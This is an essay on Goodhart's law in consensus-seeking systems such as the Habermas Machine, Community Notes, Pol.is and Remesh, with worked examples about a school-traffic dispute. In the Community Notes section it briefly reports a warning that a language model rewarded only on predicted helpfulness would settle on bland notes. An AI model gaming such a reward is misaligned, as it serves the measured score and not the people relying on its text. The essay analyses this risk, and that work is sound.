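# Goodhart's law in consensus-seeking systems: optimising for endorsement and the drift toward vague statements

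## Agreement as a measure of common ground

A consensus-seeking system is a procedure, human or automated, that writes or selects statements by how widely people endorse them. Examples include redrafting a communiqué until nobody objects and selecting, from thousands of comments on a website, the few that opposing camps both approve. Endorsement means a person's stated agreement with a statement, or a model's prediction of that agreement. It is easy to count, but people usually want such a system to produce a shared position definite enough to act on, which is much harder to measure. A text can gain more endorsement by committing its signers to less.

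Suppose a town asks a group of residents what it should do about traffic outside a primary school at drop-off time. Here are three answers they might give:

1. The town should close Mill Lane to all vehicles except residents' from 8:00 to 9:00 on school days.
2. The town should restrict cars on Mill Lane at drop-off time.
3. The town should make Mill Lane safer for children.

A statement can gain agreement by becoming vaguer, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose residents are asked to endorse closing a street to traffic. A florist who takes deliveries at 8:30 refuses, as do a father who drives his daughter in from a village with no bus and a neighbour who thinks speed bumps would be enough. If the statement says "restrict" instead, the florist agrees, since the supplier's van might still be allowed through, and perhaps the father does too, if he might still have somewhere to stop.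 The neighbour still refuses. All three endorse a sentence about safety, along with nearly everyone who wanted the closure. An engineer asked to carry out the closure would know what sign to order, but if she were given only the safety sentence, she could put up a barrier, a speed bump or a poster and claim the residents' backing for any of them.

A group statement is a text that someone offers as a group's shared position. It is meant to record what the members actually agree on, guide whoever must decide next (here, the engineer and the council), and inform outsiders, such as people on the next street who want to know whether traffic will be diverted to theirs. A count of signatures is most relevant to the first purpose, but even there it shows only that each member accepted the words, which they may have understood differently. The engineer also needs to know which options the group has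 ruled out, and the count doesn't show this.

A general statement is sometimes the right result. If a group agrees on an aim and nothing else, the safety sentence accurately reports where its members stand. The procedure fails when it selects a general statement even though everyone would also have supported a more specific one. Perhaps the residents would all have accepted a closure with an exemption for deliveries and a drop-off bay round the corner, but the procedure chose the safety sentence because it scored higher.

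### Four systems

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that drafts statements for a small group from short opinions written by its members. The system predicts how each member would rank the drafts and uses those predictions to select one. The members can then criticise the selected draft and get a revised version.

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X in which volunteers write short notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes for helpfulness. X shows a note to all users only when raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

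Pol.is is an online tool where participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software groups participants by their voting patterns and shows the statements that have support across the groups.

Remesh is a commercial platform that asks a large group open-ended questions and has participants vote on one another's answers. It uses those votes to estimate how much support each answer has among all participants.

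Of the four, only the Habermas Machine writes text. The others select from what people have written, so any drift toward empty wording must come from the selection or from authors who learn what gets selected.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about measures of this kind is known as Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate whose relationship with national income had been steadiest, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, he said that a statistical regularity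 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his conference paper, "Problems of Monetary Management", as the first reference to the law. Goodhart intended a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only limited observation. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

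Goodhart's entry gives two reasons why a target spoils a measure, and both apply to agreement. People adjust their behaviour to meet the target. A volunteer who notices that mild notes get displayed may start writing them. The authorities who set the target also like to show that they have met it, and may change their own conduct to do so. A mediator whose employer judges her by the number of signatures has an incentive to stop at the safety sentence.

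A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives each option ω a "true" score G(ω) and a measured score M(ω) that correlates with it, and defines the discrepancy between them as ξ(ω) = M(ω) − G(ω). In a consensus-seeking system, ω can represent a candidate statement, M its endorsement, and G its worth as a shared position that people can act on. A search for high M will then find both statements with a high G and statements with a high ξ, and M alone cannot distinguish them. For simplicity, the paper mostly assumes that ξ is independent of G, which looks doubtful for group statements. Specifying the hours of a closure and its exemptions, for example, raises G because an engineer can use these details, but lowers M because they also give people reasons to refuse. If so, the discrepancy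 systematically favours empty statements.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that machine learning departs from what developers want at two points. The objective they write down is only a proxy for their intent, and training never quite achieves even that objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the optimisation is imperfect. Both problems affect an automated mediator that relies on a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how a person would rate a text. The reward model's predictions differ from what people would actually endorse, and what people would endorse differs from a position they could act on. More and better ratings reduce only the first gap, so a mediator that predicted signatures perfectly would still choose the safety sentence.

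Sometimes agreement is itself the goal, so there is no proxy to fail. *Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the newsletter Back of Mind, gives the example of a thermostat, which both measures and targets a room's temperature without making temperature a bad measure. On this reading, the law applies when people guide their decisions by proxies for a complex system's internal states, which nobody can observe directly. A club voting on a name for its newsletter is close to the thermostat, because it wants a name that most members like and the votes measure that well enough. The town differs because what its residents jointly accept is a fact about many minds, and a signature is only an outward sign of it.

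### Whether there is a true goal to miss

All of this assumes that there is some G for endorsement to depart from. In a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values, Charlie Steiner doubts that there is one even for a single person. He argues that people have no fixed set of true values for an observer to discover, and that an observer's conclusions about what someone wants depend on the circumstances, the method of inference and how the observer resolves the person's inconsistencies. The doubt seems stronger for groups. When a dozen residents disagree, it is not obvious that they have a collective position, and if they don't, the complaint that endorsement strays from common ground has no clear meaning.

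Steiner concedes in *Goodhart: Endgame* that in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people are simply wrong about what optimising the proxy will produce, and that the assumption of true values handles those cases well. A town that asks for guidance on traffic and gets a sentence in favour of safety seems to be one of these cases.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth assumes that there is a true utility function and asks when maximising a simplified version of it does harm. His model needs few assumptions. A state of the world has several features, increasing any of them uses resources, and the proxy tracks only some of them. Maximising the proxy then drives every untracked feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources left in an untracked feature could be used to increase a tracked one.

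Whether this outcome is bad depends on a condition that Neth calls Actual Balance. It holds when some untracked feature starts above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would have. The condition requires ranking states as better or worse, but not measuring how much better one is than another, and some pairs of states can be left unranked. Neth's weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that in the best attainable states, some untracked feature is above its minimum. It needs no ranking among the states below the best, but it implies only that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome.

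Suppose definiteness is the untracked feature. Actual Balance then means roughly that the residents would rather keep their unfinished draft about restricting cars than exchange it for a sentence with no content, however many people would sign that sentence. One can believe this without believing that a single correct number measures common ground. A weakness of the analogy is that Neth's result requires a trade-off between definiteness and endorsement, and how far real wording involves one is an empirical question. The result also concerns the long run, and Neth allows that a proxy can improve things for a while.

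Calling the safety sentence a worse result still requires a standard for judging results. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *Recursive Goodhart's Law* that every such standard, when examined closely, has a Goodhart problem too. If the town scored statements by how many concrete details they contained, a statement could gain points by specifying the colour of the barrier while leaving open whether to build one.

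The goal of seeking consensus is a shared position definite enough to act on. Members accept the text and agree on what it permits and forbids, and the text rules out enough that someone acting on it could fail to follow it. This goal has to be stated in ordinary language, because any score for it is open to the same suspicion as endorsement.

### Generality and ambiguity

A text can collect signatures and still miss this goal in two ways. The first is generality, also called abstraction, which means ruling out few possibilities. The safety sentence is general. The florist, the father and the engineer all understand it the same way, and would agree, if asked, that it permits the barrier, the speed bump and the poster. It gains signatures because it conflicts with hardly anyone's preferred option.

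A text is ambiguous when people read it differently and then disagree about what it permits. Even a specific statement can be ambiguous. The sentence "The town should close Mill Lane to through traffic from 8:00 to 9:00 on school days" names a street, an hour and a closure. A father takes "through traffic" to mean drivers who cut across town without stopping, so he thinks he can still pull up and let his daughter out. A mother who wanted the full closure takes it to mean everyone who does not live on the lane, including him. Both sign the statement, but each has a different, definite policy in mind.

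Neth's distinction between kinds of proxy helps to show why generality and ambiguity need separate treatment. Some proxies leave out part of the goal, while others track something outside the goal that tends to accompany it. Optimising for endorsement favours general statements because endorsement doesn't measure definiteness, which is part of the goal. Ambiguity involves the second kind of proxy. Signatures usually accompany a common understanding, but people can sign the same ambiguous statement while understanding it differently. Much real wording, such as "appropriate measures", is both general and ambiguous. "Vagueness" here covers both when the difference doesn't matter.

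Asking everyone who signed about a concrete case can distinguish the two problems. For example, may a parent stop on Mill Lane at 8:40 to let a child out? Nearly all who signed the safety sentence will say that it doesn't forbid this, while those who signed the sentence about through traffic will disagree with each other. The safety sentence needs more content, and will probably lose some signatures when it is added. The other sentence needs a definition of "through traffic"; adding detail elsewhere, such as a start date or a fine, would not resolve the disagreement. A scoring rule that rewarded specific wording would mark down the safety sentence but pass the one about through traffic.

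## How the systems compute agreement

To choose between two texts, a consensus-seeking system has to turn many people's reactions into a single score or ranking. Its designers decide what counts as an endorsement and how far one person's enthusiasm can make up for another's reluctance. These decisions can change which text wins, even when nobody's opinion changes.

### From a written opinion to a predicted rating

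A forerunner of the Habermas Machine, also from DeepMind, uses the simplest arithmetic to compute agreement. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues worked with small groups of people in the UK. Each member read a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads, and wrote a short opinion. A language model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, then used the question and opinions to produce 16 candidate statements.

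A reward model then scored every candidate once for each member. It took the question, that member's opinion and the candidate as input, and produced a single number representing how likely someone with that opinion was to agree with the candidate. To train it, the researchers asked participants to rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale, then converted the ratings into pairs, each recording which of two statements a person with a certain opinion preferred. They discarded pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, because training was faster and the predictions were better without them. This left about 10,400 pairs for the final version. The pairs don't record where on the scale a person stops agreeing.

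The next step combines the members' scores. Bakker and colleagues used a social welfare function, a formula from welfare economics that turns the utilities of individuals into one figure for the group. For m people with predicted agreement u₁ to uₘ, the figure is

W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₘ^(1−α)) / m )^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α, which is zero or more, expresses aversion to inequality. At α = 0, which economists call the utilitarian case, the exponents disappear and W is the ordinary mean, so a one-point gain counts the same whoever receives it. As α rises, low scores weigh more heavily, and in the limit W equals the lowest score in the group. This limit is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging an arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W is instead defined as the geometric mean (the mth root of the product of the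 scores).

The system computes W for all 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest W. Machine-learning researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of texts generated.

### Two statements on a seven-point scale

Suppose five residents rate two statements about Mill Lane from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 or more counts as agreeing. Statement A, the full closure, gets 7, 7, 7, 4 and 3. All five residents give statement B a 5. The scores below use these ratings in place of predicted ones.

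| Score | Statement A | Statement B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 5.60 | 5.00 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.28 | 5.00 | A |
| Welfare at α = 2 | 4.94 | 5.00 | B |
| Lowest rating (α → ∞) | 3 | 5 | B |
| Share agreeing | 60% | 100% | B |

B gets 5.00 at every α because its ratings are all equal, while A's figure falls as α rises. B overtakes A when α reaches about 1.8, but nobody could defend that value to the residents as obviously fairer than 1.7 or 1.9.

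Unlike the mean, the share of residents who agree doesn't depend on how far a score is above the threshold. Replacing A with B lowers the three enthusiasts' scores from 7 to 5 and raises the other two residents' scores by three points in total, so the mean falls. The share rises, because the other two residents now count as agreeing and the enthusiasts still do. A drafter trying to raise the share can keep softening a text without losing supporters until an enthusiast's score drops below 5.

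The mean protects less against softening than this example might suggest. If a third statement got 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5, its mean would be 5.6, the same as A's. A softened statement that lowered the enthusiasts' scores slightly less than this would win under the mean as well.

Researchers can also select by one measure and report success by another. Bakker and colleagues' main system selected for the highest mean, but one of their headline results uses the threshold. In 40.8% of the rounds where the original question had divided the group, the system produced a candidate that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Between A and B, only B meets that standard.

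### Changing the welfare function

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of α affected how people rated the selected statements. They had the same model select candidates by the mean, by the product and by the minimum. Groups rated the results, and the researchers calculated all three kinds of welfare from the actual ratings. If the choice had the expected effect, candidates selected for the highest mean should have had the best mean, and those selected for the highest minimum should have had the best minimum.

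No selection rule had a reliable advantage on its own measure. In the only comparison distinguishable from chance, candidates chosen for their mean rating did better on the minimum rating than candidates chosen for their minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean was already raising the ratings of the least satisfied members, which left the other rules little to add.

At least two other explanations are possible. One model wrote all the candidates from the same opinions, so a group's 16 drafts may seldom have included a pair as different as A and B. The minimum also requires comparing the levels of different people's scores, and training on pairs doesn't fix those levels. Adding a constant to all of one member's scores would change neither the predictions about that member's preferences nor which candidate has the highest mean. But it could change which member appears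 worst off, and so which candidate has the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues say they assumed comparable scores for simplicity.

The null result is therefore good evidence that the welfare function made little difference in this system, with these drafts. It doesn't show that the function would matter little when choosing between A and B, where the arithmetic determines the choice.

### A simulated election

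*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which has the same two parts as its forerunner but combines the predictions differently. For each member, the system ranks the candidates by predicted preference. It then treats these rankings as ballots in an election, which avoids comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's.

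The system counts the ballots by the Schulze method. For every pair of candidates, the method counts how many voters rank each above the other, and a candidate that beats all the others head to head wins. There may be no such candidate, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In a group of nine, X might beat Y by 7 to 2, Y beat Z by 6 to 3, and Z beat X by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win. The chain from X to Z through Y has a strength of 6, while Z's direct win over X has a strength of only 5, so X places above Z. X also places above Y, and wins.

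Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with independence of clones, which means that near-identical options don't split the vote. The Schulze method has this property. A language model asked for many drafts will write several that differ by a few words. If each voter named only a favourite, supporters of a closure might divide among five versions of it and lose to a single sentence about safety that fewer people preferred.

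With only A and B on the ballot, A wins by three votes to two. The election and the mean agree here, but they can differ. Suppose A had got 7, 7, 4, 4 and 4. Its mean would be 5.2, still above B's, but three of the five residents would now rank B first and B would win. Their preference for B is slight, but the election counts only which statement each resident prefers, not by how much. With more than two candidates, each pairwise contest works the same way, so any statement, mild or bold, wins if most members rank it above each alternative. In a group of five, two strong opponents can't stop A from winning, though they would make it lose under the minimum.

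The members later rank a few of the system's statements themselves, and the system counts those rankings by the same rule. It remains partly unclear what an endorsement means. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a group statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. In that case, a high rating from the father in the Mill Lane example might mean only that he thinks the text fairly describes where the residents stand, and the engineer would be wrong to read it as his consent to a closure.

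### Approval that a viewpoint doesn't explain

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter (now X). At first, a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful, according to Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in *The Making of Community Notes*. A large enough crowd from one political camp could meet that threshold alone. The team replaced this threshold with a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree endorse the same note.

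Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula. The algorithm predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The term μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The term iᵤ is the leniency of this rater, since some people approve of nearly everything. The product fᵤ · fₙ represents viewpoint. Its two factors place the rater and the note on a common axis, and the product raises the prediction when both lie on the same side and lowers it when they lie on opposite sides. The axis has no preassigned meaning, and the algorithm infers the positions from who has agreed with whom in the past. The last term, iₙ, is the note intercept, which serves as the note's score. It is the approval that the other terms do not explain.

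This use of the intercept depends on how the algorithm estimates the terms. It looks for the values that make the following sum, taken over all the ratings, as small as possible:

(r − r̂)² + 0.15 (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first part is the prediction error, and the others are penalties for large values. The penalty for an intercept is five times that for a viewpoint term of the same size. When a shared viewpoint can explain the approval, placing the note on its supporters' side of the axis therefore incurs a smaller penalty than raising its intercept. A high intercept reduces the error enough to outweigh its penalty only when approval comes from both ends of the axis. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, Twitter showed a note publicly if its intercept reached 0.40.

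An invented example shows how this differs from counting votes. Let μ be 0.3, let all raters be equally lenient, with iᵤ = 0, and let every rater sit at either +1 or −1 on the axis. Nine raters at +1 call note P helpful, and one rater at −1 calls it unhelpful. A viewpoint of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.2 reproduce these ratings exactly, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 is 0. Note Q has five raters at each end, and four out of five at each end call it helpful. Its viewpoint is 0 and its intercept is 0.5, which gives a prediction of 0.8 for everyone. P, with 90% approval, would have passed the old rule, but its intercept is too low for the new one. Q has only 80% approval and would have failed the old rule, yet it passes the new one. (These figures leave out the penalties. With μ and the raters' terms held fixed, the penalties would lower P's intercept to about 0.17 and Q's to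 about 0.43, so the outcome is the same.)

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, express nearly the same score as an average. After the general tendency, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint are subtracted from each rating of a note, the intercept is the sum of the remainders divided by slightly more than the number of ratings. They apply the penalty once per note instead of once per rating, so it mainly affects notes with few ratings, pulling their scores toward zero. Every rater has equal weight in this average.

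The algorithm decides which raters to count before it computes the final scores. After a first run, it compares people's early ratings with the notes' provisional labels and drops raters who matched those labels less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for note writers together removed about half of all raters and ratings in the Birdwatch data. Goyal and colleagues propose a more gradual version that weights each rater by how closely their ratings, adjusted for viewpoint, follow the estimated quality of notes. On heavily rated notes, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard one.

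Goyal and colleagues call the intercept "note quality", but they acknowledge that no ground truth exists to check it against. Both methods estimate quality from the ratings, so specific wording raises a note's score only if raters on both sides rate the note higher for it.

There is some evidence that specific notes can win agreement from both sides. The interviewer in *The Making of Community Notes* had looked through notes that the algorithm placed far to one side and found them less specific, such as general assurances that the 2020 election was fair. The notes that both sides found helpful tended to point out that a particular statistic was wrong or that a photograph came from an event three years earlier. This is one reader's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that bridging scores don't necessarily reward vague text. The subject matter may explain this. People who disagree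 about an election can still look up the date of a photograph, but the florist and the father can't settle whether to close Mill Lane by looking up a fact.

This could change if the score guided how notes are written as well as which ones are selected. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models to write notes, with the predicted intercept as the reward. They warn that a model trained on that reward alone would soon settle on "a safe, bland optimum", and they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

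### Agreement rates within groups

A designer who already knows which groups disagree can compare them directly. In 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in online dialogues on Remesh to find demands they could make jointly. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose among the participants' statements. The organisers expected the sides to send unequal numbers of people, and a pooled percentage would have given the larger side more say. If 80 people came from one side and 20 from the other, a statement supported by 90% of the larger side and 40% of the smaller would have 80% support overall.

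They therefore scored each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group:

a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. The statement in the example scores 40%. Each share is partly a prediction, since Remesh predicts the missing votes.

This score is less strict than the lowest individual rating, because a statement can reach 84% in every group, as this project's final statements did, while some people in each group reject it. The score works less well when the organisers define many groups, by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side. A low figure for one small subgroup, which may be a mistaken prediction, then excludes a statement that bridges the main division. Konya and colleagues therefore also applied the Community Notes formula to votes to agree or disagree, and admitted a statement if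 it did well on either score.

Pol.is groups participants by how they vote, then scores a statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates. Suppose one statement has rates of 90% and 50% in two groups, and another has 65% in both. The products are 0.45 and about 0.42, so the first statement scores higher, although scoring by the lowest rate would favour the second. Multiplication lets strong support in one group make up for weaker support in another, as the geometric mean does for individuals, but if nobody in a group agrees, the product is zero.

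Both scores are calculated from votes to agree or disagree, so they apply the same kind of threshold as the Mill Lane example. If the residents voted on A and B, everyone who agreed with A would also agree with B, as would two more people. A could not then score higher than B, however the residents were grouped and whether the system used the minimum of the groups' agreement rates or their product. A score that uses the full ratings, or at least each person's ranking, can still choose A. How strongly a system favours statements that everyone mildly accepts depends on which of these scores its designers choose.

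A specific text can also get mild ratings. B could be the vague sentence about making Mill Lane safer, to which nobody objects, or the closure with a delivery exemption and a drop-off bay round the corner, which everybody can accept but nobody loves. If each text got five ratings of 5, they would tie on every score described here, although the engineer could carry out only the second.

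## Why general claims collect more agreement

If residents reason consistently, a statement about Mill Lane will get at least as many signatures as any statement that entails it, whoever they are. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The town should close Mill Lane to cars and open a drop-off bay round the corner" entails "The town should open a drop-off bay round the corner". Residents who accept the first statement also accept the second, and some others may want the bay without the closure.

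In general, if S entails T, and A(S) is the share of people who accept S, then A(S) ≤ A(T). The same holds within each group in the town, so T does at least as well on the scores that combine groups' agreement rates. Every chain of entailments ends in a tautology, a sentence true in all possible cases, such as "Either the town should close Mill Lane or it shouldn't". Every consistent person accepts it, so no statement can score higher.

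The inequality allows ties, so a general statement gets more agreement than a specific one only where people disagree about the details. Such disagreement is the usual reason for bringing in a mediator.

The philosopher Karl Popper emphasised a similar relationship in science. A theory with more content makes more predictions that could be wrong, so it is less probable. A weather forecaster who cared only about being right, for example, could predict every day that the temperature will stay above absolute zero. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* explains, he rejected the view that scientists should prefer the more probable of two theories, because scientists value theories they can test severely.

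On Popper's account, a theory with more content always has a lower probability, but a more specific statement has to get less agreement than a general one only when it entails the general one. For example, "close the lane and open a bay" specifies more than "install speed bumps", but neither entails the other, so the first could easily be more popular.

### How much a statement rules out

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) tried to quantify the content of a sentence. They started from the principle that if one sentence entails another, the first asserts everything the second does and possibly more. They then took a sentence's content to be the possible states of the world it excludes. Their theory covers declarative sentences in very simple artificial languages, so applying it to a recommendation requires a small change, replacing the possible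 states with the plans a town could carry out.

Suppose the town is considering four measures: closing Mill Lane to cars at drop-off time, opening a drop-off bay, posting a warden at the crossing and installing speed bumps. It can take or leave each one, which makes 16 possible plans. If all the plans count equally, a statement's prior probability p is the fraction of them that it leaves open. (An ambiguous statement leaves open different plans for different readers, and gains agreement by a separate route.) Carnap and Bar-Hillel offer two measures of content:

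cont = 1 − p

inf = −log₂ p

The first measure is the share of plans that the statement rules out. The second is in bits, with one bit for each time the statement halves the number of plans left. Both are zero for a tautology.

They kept two measures because no single one satisfied all their intuitions. One intuition was that when someone learns several unrelated facts in turn, each should add as much information as the one before. Under inf, each adds one bit, but under cont the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. Another was that two sentences together should never contain more information than the sum of what they contain separately, which is true of cont but not always of inf.

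Here are three statements, each of which entails the next, with invented figures for how many of five residents accept them.

| The town should… | Plans left open | Prior probability | Bits | Agreement | Agreement × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take all four measures | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| open the bay and post a warden | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 4/5 | 1.60 |
| take at least one of the four measures | 15 | 15/16 | 0.09 | 5/5 | 0.09 |

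The last statement scores highest on agreement alone, but it rules out only the plan of doing nothing. The middle one scores highest when agreement is multiplied by bits. It would let the engineer start work on the bay with the support of four of the five residents.

The product is only one way to combine the two quantities. Using cont instead of bits gives the same winner here, with scores of 0.19, 0.60 and 0.06. But if three residents accepted all four measures, multiplying by bits would favour the full package, by 2.4 to 1.6, while multiplying by cont would still narrowly favour the bay and the warden, by 0.60 to 0.56. The residents' opinions don't determine which measure of content is right. The figures also depend on counting all 16 plans equally. If the town could never afford all four measures, excluding that plan would increase a statement's measured content without giving the engineer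 any new information.

Contradictions cause a different problem. A text that told the town both to close the lane to all cars and to keep it open to them would rule out every plan, so it would have infinitely many bits and win with one careless signature. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this feature of their theory, remarking that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes an alternative from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He counts only true statements as information and measures how closely they fit the actual situation, so contradictions contain none. This works for a claim such as how many guests will come to a dinner, but a recommendation about traffic has no actual figure to match. Designers can also ask for content without measuring it. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes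 prompting a language model for a very high level of detail and setting a minimum length for statements.

### Larger groups

Suppose a draft contains ten claims, and each person accepts each claim with probability 0.7, independently of other people and of the other claims. In a group of n people, a mediator who keeps only the claims everyone accepts will keep an average of 10 × 0.7ⁿ claims. For five people, the average is about 1.7. For ten people, it is about 0.28, and about three in four groups will have no claims left. For fifty people, it is about two ten-millionths.

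This collapse depends on requiring unanimity. The table shows the average number of claims that survive under less strict rules.

| Share of people who must accept a claim | Claims kept by 5 people | Claims kept by 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | practically none |
| 80% | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 9.5 |

In a large group, the share of people who accept each claim will usually be close to 70%, so most claims pass a 60% threshold and fail an 80% one. Enlarging the group removes content when the threshold is above the typical level of support, and can add content when the threshold is below it.

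Real claims also differ in how much support they have. If five of the ten had 99% support and the other five had 41%, the average would still be 70%, but a group of fifty would unanimously accept about three claims, almost certainly all from the first five. A statement made of those claims would be accurate and might be long, but it would give the engineer little guidance on the questions that divided the town.

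Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, also warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that simply applying its procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". Their earlier experiments produced informative statements in groups of up to five people, but they caution that this may not generalise to much larger and more diverse populations. They have not tested how serious the risk is with an experiment on large groups.

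Greater computing capacity wouldn't remove the risk. Tessler and colleagues note that the largest context windows, the amount of text a language model can consider at once, grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, says AI mediators can already synthesise hundreds or thousands of opinions. But a mediator that reads 1,000 opinions without error still has to find something that the people who wrote them will accept. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) lists how longer input affects output quality as an open question. It points out that even an experiment with 100 people, which used a different method, always divided them into groups of at most 20.

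### Small groups first

Tessler and colleagues propose hierarchical aggregation, which works upwards from small groups. In their example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine finds common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. They suggest this could work better than combining all the opinions directly and would be easier to check, since residents could inspect the statements at every level.

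Grouping residents into tables and clusters doesn't prevent bland statements if each level keeps only what everyone accepts. A claim passes a table only if all ten members accept it, a cluster only if all ten tables keep it, and the last stage only if all ten clusters keep it. It therefore survives only if all 1,000 residents accept it. With the earlier probability of 0.7, the chance of this is ((0.7¹⁰)¹⁰)¹⁰, or 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as if a mediator had asked everyone at once.

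Tables could instead choose different claims and leave the next level to find a statement that follows from each of them. Suppose the ten tables in a cluster each recommend a different measure, and each recommendation contains one bit of information. The strongest statement that follows from each recommendation is that the town should take at least one of the ten measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give the information content of a statement of this form as 0.0014 bits.

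Majority voting avoids this loss. If each level keeps whatever at least six of its ten members accept, a claim with 70% support is almost certain to reach the top. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016), an earlier proposal that uses groups of three, also builds on evidence that small groups can reach the majority-rule outcome. However, the final text may lack broad support. A claim could reach the top with only 216 supporters out of 1,000 if six people accepted it at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes this pattern unlikely, but it could arise if people sat with their neighbours and opinion varied from street to street.

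The proposal may still help because the Habermas Machine not only filters claims but also writes new drafts at each level and revises them after criticism. People at a table might discover, for example, that the father would accept a closure if it came with a bay. Suppose such revisions raised each person's chance of accepting each claim from 0.7 to 0.95. A table of ten would then unanimously accept about 60% of claims, up from 2.8%. The chance that all 1,000 residents would accept any of them would still be negligible, so the higher levels would also need to find compromises.

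Finding those compromises may be harder. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) observes that when large deliberations use small groups, participants are unlikely to hear the views of other groups. The father at table 3 might never learn why the florist at table 40 needs her 8:30 delivery. A cluster's mediator would have to infer from two short table statements what the father and the florist would each give up. It might also assume that all ten members of a table fully support its statement, although some barely accepted it. If the final statement were bland, however, the council could still read the 100 table statements, which might be much more detailed. Tessler and colleagues say that hierarchical aggregation needs testing in real settings.

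### Where the argument fails

The entailment argument assumes that people who sign a statement mean that the right plan is among those it leaves open. They might instead mean that they would accept any plan it leaves open, which is a stronger claim. The inequality then reverses, because if S entails T, T leaves open every plan that S does, so anyone who would accept all of T's plans would also accept all of S's. A tautology gets the least agreement, because it allows the engineer to do anything, including nothing. On this reading, the father would refuse to sign "The town should close Mill Lane to cars at drop-off time", which permits a closure without a bay, but would sign a longer sentence that also requires the bay.

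The sense people have in mind may depend on what will happen next. Residents who know the engineer starts work on Monday have good reason to check everything a sentence permits. Participants in an experiment have less reason to check if no council will act on the text. If so, general statements should gain the most agreement when they have few practical consequences.

The stronger sense also helps explain why people may reject a platitude as evasive. A mother who has campaigned for a closure agrees that the town should make Mill Lane safer, but she may refuse to sign a sentence that would let the council put up a poster and claim her support. A related puzzle is Ross's paradox, named after the Danish jurist Alf Ross. Under the usual rules for "or", an instruction to post a letter entails an instruction to post it or burn it, but nobody who gave the first would want to give the second. "The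 town should take at least one of the four measures" has the same form, so its unanimous support in the example is less secure than the logic suggests.

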